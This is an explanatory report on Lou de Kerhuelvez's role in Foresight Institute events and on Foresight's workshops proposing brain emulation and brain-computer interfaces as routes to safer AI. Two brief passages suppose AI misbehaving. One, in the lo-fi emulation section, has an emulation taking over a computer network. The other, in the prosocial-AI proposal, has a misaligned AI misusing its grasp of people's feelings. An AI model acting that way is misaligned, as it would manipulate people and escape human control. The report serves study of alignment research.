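# Lou de Kerhuelvez and the Foresight Institute's neurotechnology events for AI safety

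## Who is Lou de Kerhuelvez, and what did they do for Foresight's neurotechnology events?

Lou de Kerhuelvez is an event organiser and researcher who worked as a program director at the Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. Foresight holds workshops and online seminars on neurotechnology, meaning tools that record, map, stimulate or model the nervous system. A recurring subject is whether such tools could make advanced AI safer. De Kerhuelvez's role in this programme was mostly peripheral. They hosted the DeSci Paris workshop and Vision Weekend Europe, where neurotechnology was one theme among several. They spoke at DeSci Bangkok in November 2024, and Foresight announced them as a speaker at LabWeek Field Building, a June 2024 conference with a neurotechnology track concerned with AI safety. Allison Duettmann and Anders Sandberg chaired the specialist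 neurotechnology workshops in 2023 and 2024, and Duettmann introduced the one in 2025.

Christine Peterson and nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded Foresight in 1986. It runs events and gives grants, prizes and fellowships, and Peterson is now its interim president, according to Foresight Institute's *About* page. Duettmann joined in 2015, was president and chief executive until October 2026, and remains on the board, according to her Foresight Institute profile, *Allison Duettmann*.

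### The technologies under discussion

Policy Horizons Canada's *AI and Neurotechnology* (2025), a government brief, defines neurotechnology as devices that connect directly to the nervous system and either read the brain's electrical signals or alter them through stimulation. Some are implanted surgically, while others work from outside the body and are less invasive but less capable. Foresight uses the word more broadly, to include maps and computer models of the brain.

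A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. For example, a BCI can let a paralysed person move a cursor by trying to move a hand. Neural recording, the reading part, measures the activity of neurons in a living brain. The electrode cap that hospitals use to look for epilepsy does this coarsely, because it picks up the combined activity of a large number of cells through the skull.

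Connectomics maps which neurons connect to which, usually from images of preserved tissue. The neuroscientist Bobby Kasthuri called this map a wiring diagram in the title of a seminar for Foresight's neurotechnology group, *Mapping the Brain's Wiring Diagram at Industrial Scale*. A house's wiring diagram shows which switch controls which lamp, but not which lamps are on. Similarly, a map of neural connections doesn't show which neurons are active at a given moment, so researchers have to measure that while the brain is working.

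Whole brain emulation (WBE) would be a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does, much as software can let a laptop run games written for an old console by copying what the console's hardware did. In hi-fi emulation, one of two proposed routes, researchers would build the model from a detailed scan of a brain's cells and connections. In lo-fi emulation, they would build a simpler approximation, learned largely from behaviour and recorded brain activity. Catalin Mitelut, a neuroscientist at New York University and the University of Basel, calls these routes structural and functional in the description of *Neurotech Evenings*, a set of small workshops on the functional route, which starts from recordings of live animals.

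Understanding the link to AI requires two more terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. In the announcement of its annual *Neurotechnology Workshop*, Foresight suggested that brain technology might be one of the protective technologies, for instance by helping people to collaborate or compete with AI systems.

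### Vision Weekend Europe

De Kerhuelvez had two titles at Foresight. The web address of their old staff profile includes the words "director meta-projects", and *Foresight's May Newsletter* (2024) introduced them as "our Program Director". The second title was in use by December 2023, when it appeared in *Lou de Kerhuelvez* (2023), an entry on Live Forever Club, a membership site about longevity. They are no longer on Foresight's team list.

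In the staff profile, the Foresight Institute credited Lou de Kerhuelvez with hosting the DeSci Paris workshop and Vision Weekend Europe, and with promoting the institute and its Existential Hope programme, which encourages people to imagine good long-term futures. The profile has no dates, and it is unclear whether hosting meant choosing the speakers, finding the venue and looking after guests, or both.

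Vision Weekends are Foresight's annual festivals, one in the United States and one in Europe. The event in the profile is the November 2023 gathering. Foresight advertised it as "Vision Weekend France", but also titled its page for the weekend *Vision Weekend Europe 2023* and headed its notice on the forum LessWrong *Foresight Vision Weekend Europe Edition* (2023).

Foresight held its 2022 and 2023 European weekends at the Château du Feÿ, a seventeenth-century castle about 90 minutes from Paris. De Kerhuelvez helps build Feÿtopia, a temporary commune that meets there from January to May each year, as they write in their Foresight Institute profile, *Lou Viquerat de Kerhuelvez*, which uses their longer surname. This connection seems likely to have brought Foresight to the château, though Foresight gives no reason for the choice.

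They spoke at Vision Weekend France, held on 18–20 November 2022, and Foresight published the talk as *The Foresight Institute 2.0 @ Vision Weekend France 2022*. The title suggests that the talk was about the institute's future rather than neurotechnology. *Vision Weekends 2022* (2022), Foresight's combined list of sessions from that year's French and American weekends, includes neurotechnology sessions such as "Economic Implications of Human-Brain Emulations", "Near-term Neurotech & Ethical Conundra" and one on what to expect from BCIs in the medium term.

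The 2023 weekend, which *5 Days Left to Buy Your Vision Weekend General Tickets* (2023) dates to 17–19 November, had more on the subject. On the Saturday afternoon, four panellists discussed neurotechnology for 40 minutes: Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Bradley Love of University College London, the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University, and Brett Kagan. The Foresight Institute agenda also included a talk by Trent McConaghy of Ocean Protocol on AI, blockchain technology and BCIs, a "Brain in a Dish" demonstration, and an hour-long discussion on the Sunday led by the neurotechnology speakers. Duettmann gave the welcome. The agenda does not list de Kerhuelvez, so the evidence for their hosting is the staff profile.

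Foresight released the panel as a podcast episode with a short list of highlights, in *Vision Weekend France*. The panellists thought that brain emulation was becoming a viable prospect as the tools improved. Their example was expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that a microscope can pick out finer detail. They valued it for imaging neurons on a larger scale. But the mapping was turning out to be more complex than researchers had expected. The panellists wanted biologists and computer scientists to work together more closely, and they also considered using brain cells as an engineering material for intelligent devices. They ended by cautioning that the field should reach smaller milestones before anyone pictures the wider potential of emulation.

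These highlights are the organiser's summary of a longer conversation. They don't attribute points to individual panellists, and they include no dates, costs or estimates of how far away emulation might be. They also don't mention AI safety, so the panel is better evidence that people at Foresight's European festival took emulation seriously than that anyone there argued for it as a safety measure.

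In 2024 the European weekend moved to Bückeburg Palace in Germany, where it ran on 12–14 July. Juan Benet, the founder of the technology company Protocol Labs, talked about accelerating neurotechnology with fast grants, and PK Douglas of Neurotrust AI spoke on improving cognition without surgery. Duettmann again gave the introduction. Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Europe 2024* (2024) does not list de Kerhuelvez among the presenters. The only source for their hosting is an undated staff profile, so it is uncertain whether they also hosted the German edition.

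### Decentralised science in Paris and Bangkok

The other event in the staff profile belongs to decentralised science (DeSci), a loose movement built on the earlier push for open science. Its members want a more open and globally accessible alternative to the current scientific system, and many use blockchain tools to fund research or share results.

Foresight held the second DeSci Paris with the CNRS, France's national research organisation, on 15–16 July 2023 at Sorbonne Université, as the institute announced in *Foresight June Newsletter* (2023). The first day focused on mapping AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Participants drew "tech trees", diagrams that show which advances depend on which others, so that a newcomer or a funder can see where a field is stuck. In one session, Duettmann and Maryna Poliakowa led a group through trees for biotechnology, nanotechnology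 and neurotechnology. In another, participants used large language models to help build trees.

Foresight Institute's *DeSci Workshop Paris* lists de Kerhuelvez on a 35-minute panel that morning, "Ethics and Regulation of DeSci", with Duettmann, Marina Markezic and one other speaker. The panel was their only listed contribution, and it concerned the governance of science in general. De Kerhuelvez hosted the event, but other people ran its neurotechnology sessions.

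Much the same is true of DeSci Bangkok, held on 10 November 2024. Foresight Institute (2024) reported in its newsletter that "Lou de K" and a colleague, Aleksandra Smilek, had joined Benet, Mitelut and Paul Kohlhaas of Molecule there to explore what blockchain could do for research. The programme included presentations of AI, neurotechnology and biotechnology projects. *DeSci Bangkok* offered five researchers the chance to pitch for prizes of between $2,000 and $5,000, and listed de Kerhuelvez among the speakers.

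Two of the others had a direct interest in brains. Mitelut works on functional emulation, and Benet had given his talk on neurotechnology grants in Germany four months earlier. But Foresight named none of the projects or prizewinners in its newsletter, so it is unclear how much of the day was spent on neurotechnology. It was another colleague, Niamh Peren, then Foresight's chief of innovation and strategy, who advocated for brain emulation on its behalf in Thailand that month. Peren gave a talk on whole brain emulation at the DevCon conference in Bangkok on 14 November, and presented the institute's plan for a $20 million endowment for the field at a gathering in Chiang Mai.

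### LabWeek Field Building

LabWeek was the event connected with de Kerhuelvez that was most closely related to AI safety. Protocol Labs started it and Foresight curated it, according to Foresight Institute's *April 2024* (2024) newsletter. It ran from 10 to 16 June 2024 in Healdsburg, California, inside Edge Esmeralda, a month-long "pop-up city" of talks and shared living. One of the four main tracks covered BCIs and whole brain emulation, and Protocol Labs' *Announcing LabWeek Field Building Edge Esmeralda in June 2024* (2024) highlighted their "potential critical role for AI safety". The organisers argued in the description of *Neurotech & AI Day 1* that the field needed to build up its capabilities quickly, because AGI seemed to be approaching fast and neurotechnology might open safer paths towards it.

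The track opened with an afternoon of talks. Sumner Norman of Forest Neurotech surveyed the past, present and future of neurotechnology for an hour. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio then described a path towards mapping the circuits of a whole mammalian brain. Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research spoke about focused research organisations, which are non-profit start-ups that each build a piece of infrastructure that a field lacks, and his colleague Anastasia Gamick spoke about Convergent Research itself. The afternoon ended with a panel on the challenges facing neurotechnology. Mitelut's evening workshops began the next day and covered functional emulation in three parts, on theory, computation and experiment.

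On 15 June the organisers tried to draw up a list of projects from the week. They planned to have a language model search the talks and notes for proposed research organisations and companies, and for technical bottlenecks that a prize might help to solve. Participants would then split up by field, rate five proposals in each category and draft any that seemed to be missing. Twenty-one people attended, according to the event page for *LabWeek Closing Session*. In *Foresight June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Foresight promised a report on the week "soon".

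It is unclear what de Kerhuelvez did there. Foresight had announced in May that they would speak, but gave no topic or track. They are not on the agenda for the opening afternoon, nor among the nine people on the early speaker list for the track, *Neurotech, WBE, BCI*. The hosts of the closing session are listed only as "Andrew & 3 others". De Kerhuelvez may have been one of the three, or may have helped with the curation as a member of Foresight's staff, but both are guesses. A talk on governance or decentralised science would have suited the programme equally well, since the organisers had allowed for both as cross-cutting topics.

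### Their own interests and later work

De Kerhuelvez's academic subject was governance. As a doctoral candidate, they studied "network sovereignties", communities that organise themselves through digital networks and take on some functions of a state.

They also spoke at TransVision, a transhumanism conference in Utrecht, on 20–21 January 2024. The other speakers included Sandberg and Randal Koene, a neuroscientist and co-founder of the brain emulation group Carboncopies. Didier Coeurnelle's announcement, *TransVision Utrecht 2024 (january, 20-21)* (2024), and Live Forever Club's listing, *Transvision Utrecht 2024* (2023), both name de Kerhuelvez but give no title for the talk. Speaking at the same conference as Koene is not evidence that de Kerhuelvez held a view on emulation.

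De Kerhuelvez's fullest first-person account is their profile on Foresight's website, where they describe themselves as an "avid salonnière" who brings people together across disciplines and gives the occasional talk. The profile does not mention brain emulation, or AI safety by name. The closest it comes to AI safety is Shift Grants, a funding programme that de Kerhuelvez started with Edge City for projects in the spirit of "d/acc", which they spell out as decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive acceleration. The "differential" and "defensive" parts are closely related to differential technology development, so de Kerhuelvez endorses the general idea of favouring protective technologies, but they do not say that neurotechnology is one of them.

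De Kerhuelvez manages programs at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness and sits on its board, according to Deep Tech Week's *California Institute for Machine Consciousness* (2026). Jim Rutt, the institute's chairman emeritus, introduced the AI researcher Joscha Bach as its founder in *EP 334 Worldviews Joscha Bach*. Bach moved in the same circles as Foresight. Protocol Labs listed him as a speaker for LabWeek, and he presented the new institute at Foresight's American Vision Weekend in 2024. Foresight Institute's profile *Joscha Bach* includes that talk.

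In their profile, de Kerhuelvez writes that the institute wants to understand consciousness "from a computationalist perspective", that is, as something a computation could produce. They describe its method as experimental philosophy, which involves stating a testable theory, running simulations, and building artefacts to explore it. They also describe an ethical aim, a culture "built on a deeper understanding of consciousness".

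The institute goes further in its *Foundational White Paper*, which is a collective position and not a statement by de Kerhuelvez. Its central claim, the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis, is that a general-purpose computer with enough resources could be conscious if its processes organised themselves in the right way. This organisation involves second-order perception, roughly a system's perception of its own perceiving, which makes the system's activity more coherent. The institute wants to test this by building artificial systems and examining how they work inside, because behaviour alone is a poor guide when a chatbot can talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any.

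## What happened at the workshops and seminars, and what was published?

Foresight has held three specialist workshops on brain technology and AI: near Oxford in May 2023, in Berkeley in May 2024 and in San Francisco in October 2025. De Kerhuelvez is not on any of the participant lists. Foresight also runs a monthly online seminar on neurotechnology.

### From Oxford to San Francisco

Duettmann and Sandberg chaired the first workshop, on 22–23 May 2023. Sandberg had co-written a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, and Foresight believed that nobody had assessed the field comprehensively since. Foresight invited thirty researchers, including neuroscientists such as Kasthuri and Koene, AI safety researchers such as Lisa Thiergart, and people from companies working on brain mapping and brain preservation.

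The workshop's premise was that software based directly on a human brain would share human values, so emulation might reduce the danger from AGI if it arrived early enough. Foresight Institute's report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), sets three conditions for this strategy: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the faster pace must not create other risks or ethical problems. Foresight asked participants to review the technology, outline paths to full emulation, judge whether it could be accelerated, and look for reasons not to try.

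Duettmann and Sandberg again chaired the 2024 workshop, which more than sixty people attended at the Lighthaven venue on 21–22 May. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* describes a more practical aim than before, to explore which neurotechnologies "could safely be advanced soon enough to matter" if AGI was fairly near. The scope had widened beyond emulation to include BCIs, genetic enhancement of human intelligence, and AI modelled on human social behaviour.

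The third workshop took place on 11–12 October 2025, according to *Workshops*, Foresight Institute's events list. Foresight named no chairs. The stated goals were to establish what the field could do, agree on shared aims and coordinate work on bottlenecks. Foresight now presented AI safety as one of several benefits, alongside medical uses and a better understanding of consciousness, but still described neurotechnology as a "possible AI defense strategy".

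The guest list also changed, with people there from the brain implant makers Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics, and from Google Research and Anthropic. Two AI safety organisations that had people at the Berkeley workshop, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety, had nobody on the 2025 list. Foresight advertised a group of 60, but its page lists 82 people, including 23 presenters.

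In 2026, Foresight held a combined workshop instead of a separate one on neurotechnology. Foresight Institute's *AI for Frontier & Meta Science* describes the workshop, held on 28–30 September for about 60 people. Its three subject areas were BCIs and emulation; longevity and nanotechnology; and better infrastructure for science. The description of the brain area is mostly about using AI models to understand biological intelligence and does not mention using brain technology to make AI safer.

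### How talks became projects

Each workshop began with short talks and ended with project pitches. In 2023 there were 21 talks, including Duettmann's introduction. Participants then formed working groups around problems raised in the talks, and most groups drew up a budget, a timeline and a measure of success. After eight presentations, participants voted for the project they found most promising. The top three received development grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

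The projects varied widely in size. One group wanted about $50,000 and six months to find the simplest organism or slice of tissue worth emulating. Another wanted around $10 million to reproduce a mouse using video, audio and machine learning, and then check the result against the live animal. A third proposed a brain model that included non-neuronal cells, and estimated that a preliminary attempt would cost $3 million and the finished version would take 50 years. Grants of a few thousand dollars could pay for only the planning stage of most of these projects.

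In 2024 participants voted earlier in the process. According to Rao's report on the event, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), Foresight set out several pathways at the start, and participants voted on approaches after three rounds of talks. They then chose their own working groups and met again to present the results and debate feasibility and risks. Rao doesn't mention any prizes for the proposals.

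The 2025 workshop used an "unconference" format for its working groups, which generally means that participants set the agenda. The closing pitches were eligible for Foresight grants, and other funders attending could also consider them.

### The three winning projects of 2023

The first-place group planned a survey of ways to image neurons, synapses and membrane proteins in three dimensions, to help funders decide which scanning methods to develop for emulation. The group expected the survey to take four to six months and cost between $5,000 and $50,000. The grant went towards a follow-up workshop where the members would write the survey.

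Three people who attended the 2023 workshop, Collins, Huffman and Koene, later published a paper with much the same aim. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2025), they calculated how long it would take to image a whole brain with $100 million worth of microscopes. With the fastest electron microscopes, a mouse brain would take about eight months and a human brain 1,667 years. Light microscopes combined with expansion microscopy could cut this to about five days for a mouse and 34 years for a human.

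The light-microscope figures are hypothetical. They are based on 4.5-fold expansion of the tissue, whereas the team that built the microscope had used 2-fold, and they don't account for the difficulty of cutting expanded tissue without losing parts of it. Storage is also an obstacle, since hard disks for the raw images of one human brain would cost about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices. Collins and colleagues thank Sandberg but don't mention the workshop or the grant, so the paper probably grew out of the winning project, but this isn't certain.

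The second-place group wanted to find the simplest set of neurons it could emulate, which might be a cluster of cells, a slice of tissue or a very small organism. It would build a computer model of the neurons, test whether the model had captured a memory, work out what information was missing, and repeat this with something more complex. The group estimated the cost at $550,000 with a partner laboratory, or just under $1 million plus building costs without one. The grant paid for a contributor's time to write a full experimental specification and submit it to funders.

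It is unclear whether anyone funded the experiment or continued the original project, but the idea of starting small remained popular. At the 2024 workshop, Koene presented a platform that would let researchers begin with simple emulation problems and move on to harder ones. In *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*, Collins argues that emulating small organisms will be a step toward emulating a human.

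The third-place group wanted to find out which uses of BCIs could improve the chances of aligning AI, meaning getting it to pursue what people intend, before AGI arrived. It suggested three experiments, according to a talk summary from Foresight Institute:

- using BCIs to increase what people can do
- forcing an advanced AI's internal activity through an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, so that the AI could not represent states foreign to a human brain
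- training a model on human brain data to stand in for human judges when developers align an AI

Hardly anyone had tested such ideas, so the group treated the choice between them as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler learns about each machine by spending money on it, and has to try them enough to find the best one without wasting too much on bad ones.

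The group proposed using an upper confidence bounds algorithm, which favors options that have had few trials. In a standard version, each option's score is its average result so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of trials and n is the number for that option. The option with the highest score gets the next trial. Suppose approach A has averaged 0.6 over ten trials and approach B has averaged 0.5 over two. A scores about 1.3 and B about 2.1, so B goes next. An option's bonus shrinks as it is tried more, so effort gradually shifts to the options that work best. In practice, the group wanted to start many experiments in parallel and continue with fewer over time.

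This is a sensible way to think about a field with many untested ideas, but the algorithm itself is a poor fit. It works best when trials are cheap, numerous and easy to score. The group expected each experiment to cost up to $1 million and the initial round to take up to six months, which would allow few rounds if AGI was close. How much an experiment helps alignment is also hard to score. The group defined success as either debunking most BCI methods or inventing new ones.

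The $1,000 was for a "tech tree" to show what BCIs can do now, what they may do later, and how each capability could reduce risk from AI. It is unclear whether the group finished it. There was another BCI working group in 2024, but none of its four listed members had been on the 2023 team.

### The four proposals of 2024

The Berkeley workshop produced proposals for hi-fi emulation, lo-fi emulation, human enhancement and prosocial AI. Participants also estimated costs and timelines for a general comparison of these pathways, and these estimates don't always match the ones in the proposals.

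| Proposal | Working group's estimate | Estimate in the general comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi emulation | Mouse: $30–400 million, 2–5 years. Human: billions of dollars, 5–15 years | Human: $2–4 billion, 10 years |
| Lo-fi emulation | Non-mammal: $2.5–10 million, 2–4 years. Mouse: $5–10 million. Human: 20 years | Mouse: over $20 million, 4 years. Human: $1–2 billion, 7 years |
| Human enhancement | Embryo editing: under $100 million, within 5 years. BCI: over $1 billion | Embryo editing: $10–100 million, under 5 years. BCI: over $1 billion, more than 5 years |
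| Prosocial AI | $1 million to start, 3 years | $1 million to start, 3 years |

The hi-fi group planned to place its emulation in a virtual environment and to pursue several imaging methods at once. It would count a functional mouse connectome, useful for developing drugs, as a success. Its estimate of 5–15 years for human data looks optimistic beside the later imaging paper. In that paper, Collins and colleagues thought light microscopy might make a human connectome feasible in roughly 25–50 years and electron microscopy would take far longer, though they suggested X-ray methods could change these timelines.

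The lo-fi group, which included Mitelut, wanted to avoid most of this mapping. Its members would test their models with interventions and chart how a model's quality depends on how finely researchers record the brain. The group estimated that a comprehensive human model would take 20 years, while the figure in the general comparison was seven. Rao describes the comparison figures as ballpark estimates and says not everyone agreed on the details.

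The enhancement group hoped that smarter people would have a better chance of making AI safe. It considered gene editing in embryos, gene therapy in adults, and BCIs that add connections or extend the cortex. Members acknowledged that smarter people might also build unsafe AGI sooner. The five years for embryo editing cover only the time until a baby is born, and that baby could not do research for about another two decades.

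The prosocial AI group wanted to build artificial agents that care about others. The agents would have to keep their own internal state within safe limits, much as an animal regulates its temperature. The design also drew on attention schema theory, according to which the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses the same machinery to model other people's. The group proposed a benchmark to test whether the agents showed empathy and a strong aversion to harming humans across many scenarios. This was by far the cheapest proposal, partly because it built on existing work and needed no brain scans. One danger was that a misaligned AI could misuse its understanding of people's feelings.

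A separate working group was updating Sandberg's 2008 roadmap. Participants in 2023 had agreed that a new edition would be useful, and Foresight had planned to publish it at the 2024 workshop, but by then the group still expected to need a few more months. The 2025 programme included a talk called "Implementing the WBE Roadmap", according to Foresight Institute.

### The online seminars

The seminars are smaller than the workshops. Each month, a guest speaker presents their work and usually takes questions afterwards, according to Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Seminar Group*. People buy an annual subscription to take part. Foresight records some sessions for its website and YouTube channel and keeps others off the record.

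Most speakers are neuroscientists or people who build neurotechnology. Past guests include Michael Graziano of Princeton on consciousness, Sumner Norman on the next generation of BCIs, and Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute on the safety of brain-like AGI, according to a Foresight Institute index of talk summaries. A more recent session by Michael Florea was titled "Plan A: How Humanity Can Survive AGI Through Neuroengineering". Audiences can be modest, with 76 people for the roboticist Josh Bongard and 32 for Bradley Roberts of the training organisation Neuromatch, according to the Foresight Institute's event pages.

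In 2023 the group held a special session on emulation and AGI before the Oxford workshop. Foresight Institute Radio's *Neurotech Special* advertised the workshop as upcoming. At the session, researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs discussed recent advances in emulation, what these meant for AGI, and the technical, ethical and social problems of replicating human intelligence. The two-sentence written summary doesn't name the speakers or report their arguments, so readers have to listen to the recording for those.

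Philip Shiu, head of engineering at Eon Systems and a member of the 2024 lo-fi group, gave a later seminar on work in which he and others took the connectome of a fruit fly and gave each neuron a simple biophysical model. According to the abstract in Foresight Institute's *Philip Shiu*, the result predicted neural activity reasonably accurately. They then embodied the model, connecting it to a body so that it could sense and act. Shiu planned to end with possible routes to embodied emulations of mammals, which he suggested "may be a path towards aligned AI".

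The fly model shows that a wiring diagram and simple neurons can reproduce some of what a brain does. But according to Collins and colleagues, a mouse brain has more than 28,000 times the volume of a fly's, and a human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse's. Success with a fly is therefore weak evidence about when a human emulation might be possible.

### What is public

Foresight published reports on the 2023 and 2024 workshops, with a paragraph on most talks and each project, and links to recordings. The reports show who proposed what, but they are summaries by the organiser and leave out much of the evidence behind the conclusions. For instance, the 2023 report says that views varied in an informal survey on when AGI might arrive and what it might threaten, and that participants tended to find short timelines plausible, but it gives no figures. It also ranks the eight projects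 by votes without giving the totals.

Much less is public about 2025. The workshop page has a highlight reel, Duettmann's introduction and recordings of six talks, but no written report or list of the projects participants pitched. The recordings cover brain mapping, simulation, animal behaviour and funding. They don't include "NeuroAI for AI Safety: Opportunities & Roadblocks", the talk on the programme that dealt most directly with safety. The discussions, unlike the recorded presentations, took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

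## How could brain technology make AI safer, according to the speakers?

Many of the speakers who linked brain technology to AI safety started from the premise of the 2023 workshop, that an emulation would share human values. Developers would then not have to write those values down and reliably build them into an AI system, which nobody knows how to do. An emulation could also run faster than a biological brain and make copies of itself, so people in this form might keep up with advanced AI or help to work out how to control it. With the three conditions from the Foresight Institute report on that workshop, the argument has four premises:

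1. An emulated human would have human values.
2. A concerted effort could speed up emulation.
3. Emulation could arrive before AGI, or at about the same time.
4. Speeding it up would not create a greater danger than the one it removes.

The case for BCIs is different because the person using one remains a biological human. But BCIs would also have to arrive in time, and work on them could speed up AI.

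### Would a copy have human values?

According to Rao, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford argued at the 2024 workshop that a successful brain emulation should start with the same values as a biological human, so nobody would have to specify them. Avramidou used evolutionary theory to explain how those values could then drift. Emulations that can copy themselves are replicators, and some will leave more copies than others. Suppose a company makes a thousand copies of an emulation that is happy to work all night, and two copies of one that insists on time with its family. Most of the emulations would then care more about work than family, even though no individual emulation's values had changed.

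Robin Hanson described an economy much like this in 2023. According to the Foresight Institute, he predicted that most emulations would be copies of the most productive humans and would work long hours for subsistence wages, though without pain, hunger or disease. These copies would be a poor sample of human values, even if they weren't hostile to people.

Avramidou answered that drift depends on the environment, which people can shape. For instance, they could try to ensure that emulations benefit from cooperating with humans. This seems feasible if one careful project runs a handful of emulations, but it would be much harder if many companies were competing to run millions.

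Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, told the 2023 workshop that emulations are an easy case for AI welfare, because something so similar to a human would probably be conscious and deserve moral consideration. If so, developers couldn't freely pause, edit or stress-test an emulated person as they do ordinary software.

### Hi-fi emulation: scanning a brain

On the hi-fi route, researchers would scan a preserved brain and use software to trace each neuron and find its connections. They would then model each neuron mathematically and run the whole network on a computer.

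The most optimistic estimate came from the speaker for Nectome, a brain preservation company, at the 2023 workshop. According to Foresight Institute, the speaker thought that scanning a human brain, including every synapse, could take less than a year and cost under $100 million, and that uploading a person might be possible within five years. Later estimates by Collins and colleagues make that look far too optimistic for existing microscopes.

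Collins had suggested a faster method at the same workshop, using the very bright X-rays produced by a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. A single adapted beamline might image an expanded human brain in about a year, though getting enough contrast to trace neurons could take longer. In 2024 participants estimated that such a beamline would cost $10–20 million, but Collins was still planning to start with small tissue samples.

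Andrew Payne of E11 Bio argued that brain maps could help with AI safety before anyone emulates a human. According to Rao's summary of the 2024 talk, Payne suggested studying the circuits behind social instincts, which might show developers how to build similar instincts into AI. Maps could also reduce the unknowns in a brain model and support BCIs that keep people involved in alignment work. Payne expected results within a decade if researchers could scale up from small samples to whole mouse brains. According to the Foresight Institute's list of recordings, mapping was still a major theme in 2025, when Payne spoke about what would be possible in five years and Kasthuri spoke about mapping at industrial scale.

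Even with a finished map of connections, researchers would still have to turn it into a model that runs, which Koene called the "translation challenge". Koene wanted researchers to practise on systems where they already know the right answer, so that they can measure their errors. Dmitri "Mitya" Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation thought the available models of single neurons were either too simple or too detailed for emulation.

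Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University raised the more basic objection that the other speakers had left out most of the cells. Jolivet told the 2023 workshop that glial cells make up 80% of the cells in the cortex and contribute to the brain's computation in ways that nobody has modelled well. Barry Bentley of the Bioengineering Research Group made a similar point about signals that bypass synapses. According to the Foresight Institute summary, synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons with correlated activity in the worm *C. elegans*. Correlation doesn't show that two neurons communicate directly, since a third could be driving both, but the figure suggests that a wiring diagram misses a lot.

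One reply is that an emulation only has to reproduce the processes that affect thought and behaviour. Michael Andregg, then at the computing company Fathom Radiant, suggested that the computing might be easier than people assumed if a circuit-level simulation was enough. Nobody knows whether it is, and the answer depends partly on what the emulation is for. A model without glia might be good enough to reproduce a reflex, but the safety argument only works if the emulated person still has the same values after months of work, which gives small errors much longer to build up.

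### Lo-fi emulation: learning from recordings

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word, without being taught grammar. Mitelut wants to apply a similar method to rodents. Under the plan presented in 2024, researchers would record electrical activity in the animals' brains as they moved around an open space, then train a model to predict what both the neurons and the animal would do next. This might avoid much of the work of finding out how the brain's parts produce its behaviour.

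Patrick Mineault, then at the AI institute Mila, thought there might already be nearly enough data to train models of this kind. Rao reports that Mineault equated a million hours of neural recordings with about a trillion tokens, the small chunks of data that such models train on. But the recordings come from different animals, so researchers have to find a way to match up their neurons. Mineault saw faster neuroscience as the immediate benefit, because scientists can see every part of a virtual brain, switch parts off and repeat an experiment exactly.

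Ann Kennedy of Scripps Research gave a talk titled "Behavior Policy Distillation through Forecasting" at the 2025 workshop. A policy here is the rule an animal uses to choose its next action, so the title suggests extracting that rule from a model trained to forecast behaviour.

Lo-fi emulation might arrive sooner than hi-fi and would be compatible with the methods developers already use to train AI. But it weakens the premise about human values. A model might imitate someone very well at work and at dinner with friends, yet its training data is unlikely to show how that person would behave if they had the chance to take over a computer network. The model would have to generalise, and it might not do so as the person would. Participants in 2024 listed this as a risk, and the hi-fi group considered its own approach safer.

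### BCIs: reading values or helping people keep up

The broadest survey of these ideas came from a two-hour workshop in January 2023, which Foresight did not run. It had a Foresight connection, though. The organisers described it as a follow-up to the November 2022 Vision Weekend in France, where de Kerhuelvez had spoken. In their write-up, Thiergart and Norman (2023), in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, group the suggestions of the 16 participants into six clusters:

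| Cluster | How it might make AI safer |
|---|---|
| BCIs to extract human knowledge | Train AI on brain recordings labelled with the values or traits they reflect |
| Neurotechnology to enhance people | Help safety researchers think better or share ideas directly |
| Understanding how people form values | Find out how people develop morally and train AI in a similar way |
| Cyborgism | Combine human and AI thinking, for example by steering a model with brain recordings instead of text |
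| Whole brain emulation | Run a person, or a team of people, as software that works on alignment |
| BCIs to create a reward signal | Train AI on people's measured reactions to what it does or proposes |

Participants thought the approaches with the greatest potential impact were also the least feasible and would take the longest. Cyborgism was the exception, since they expected it to be difficult but not to have much impact. The cost rankings are weaker evidence because nobody joined the cost group and the organisers quickly filled them in themselves.

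The reward signal is the easiest of these ideas to test. Developers often train AI on ratings from people or from other AI models. A BCI could add a person's immediate reaction, such as disgust or fear. One commenter on the write-up suggested that a simple electrode cap might be enough, or even a smartwatch that measures changes in the skin. The commenter also suggested that researchers could already check whether these signals are more trustworthy than AI ratings. But a gut reaction isn't the same as a considered judgement. Many people feel disgust at the sight of surgery but don't want AI to prevent it.

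Other speakers hoped that BCIs would help people keep up with AI. In 2023, Judd Rosenblatt of the software company AE Studio argued for trying neglected approaches to alignment, including BCIs that enhance human abilities. Rosenblatt also asked how large sums of money could speed up development of the hardware, but gave a much more modest example of what was already available, an app for quickly noting ideas and tasks so that users don't have to keep them in mind.

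Jan Kirchner of OpenAI was more cautious in 2024. Kirchner compared overseeing AI to an input-output problem, in which people struggle to keep pace with increasingly complex systems, and warned that humans could be at risk even with a direct connection to AI. A faster connection would give people more information, but they would still have to understand it. Rao also describes BCIs as an expensive, slow and high-risk route to alignment.

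### How quickly is neural recording improving?

Both lo-fi emulation and many uses of BCIs depend on recording from large numbers of neurons. Norman told the 2023 workshop that BCIs were essential for emulating brain function but were still far from covering all the neurons in a brain.

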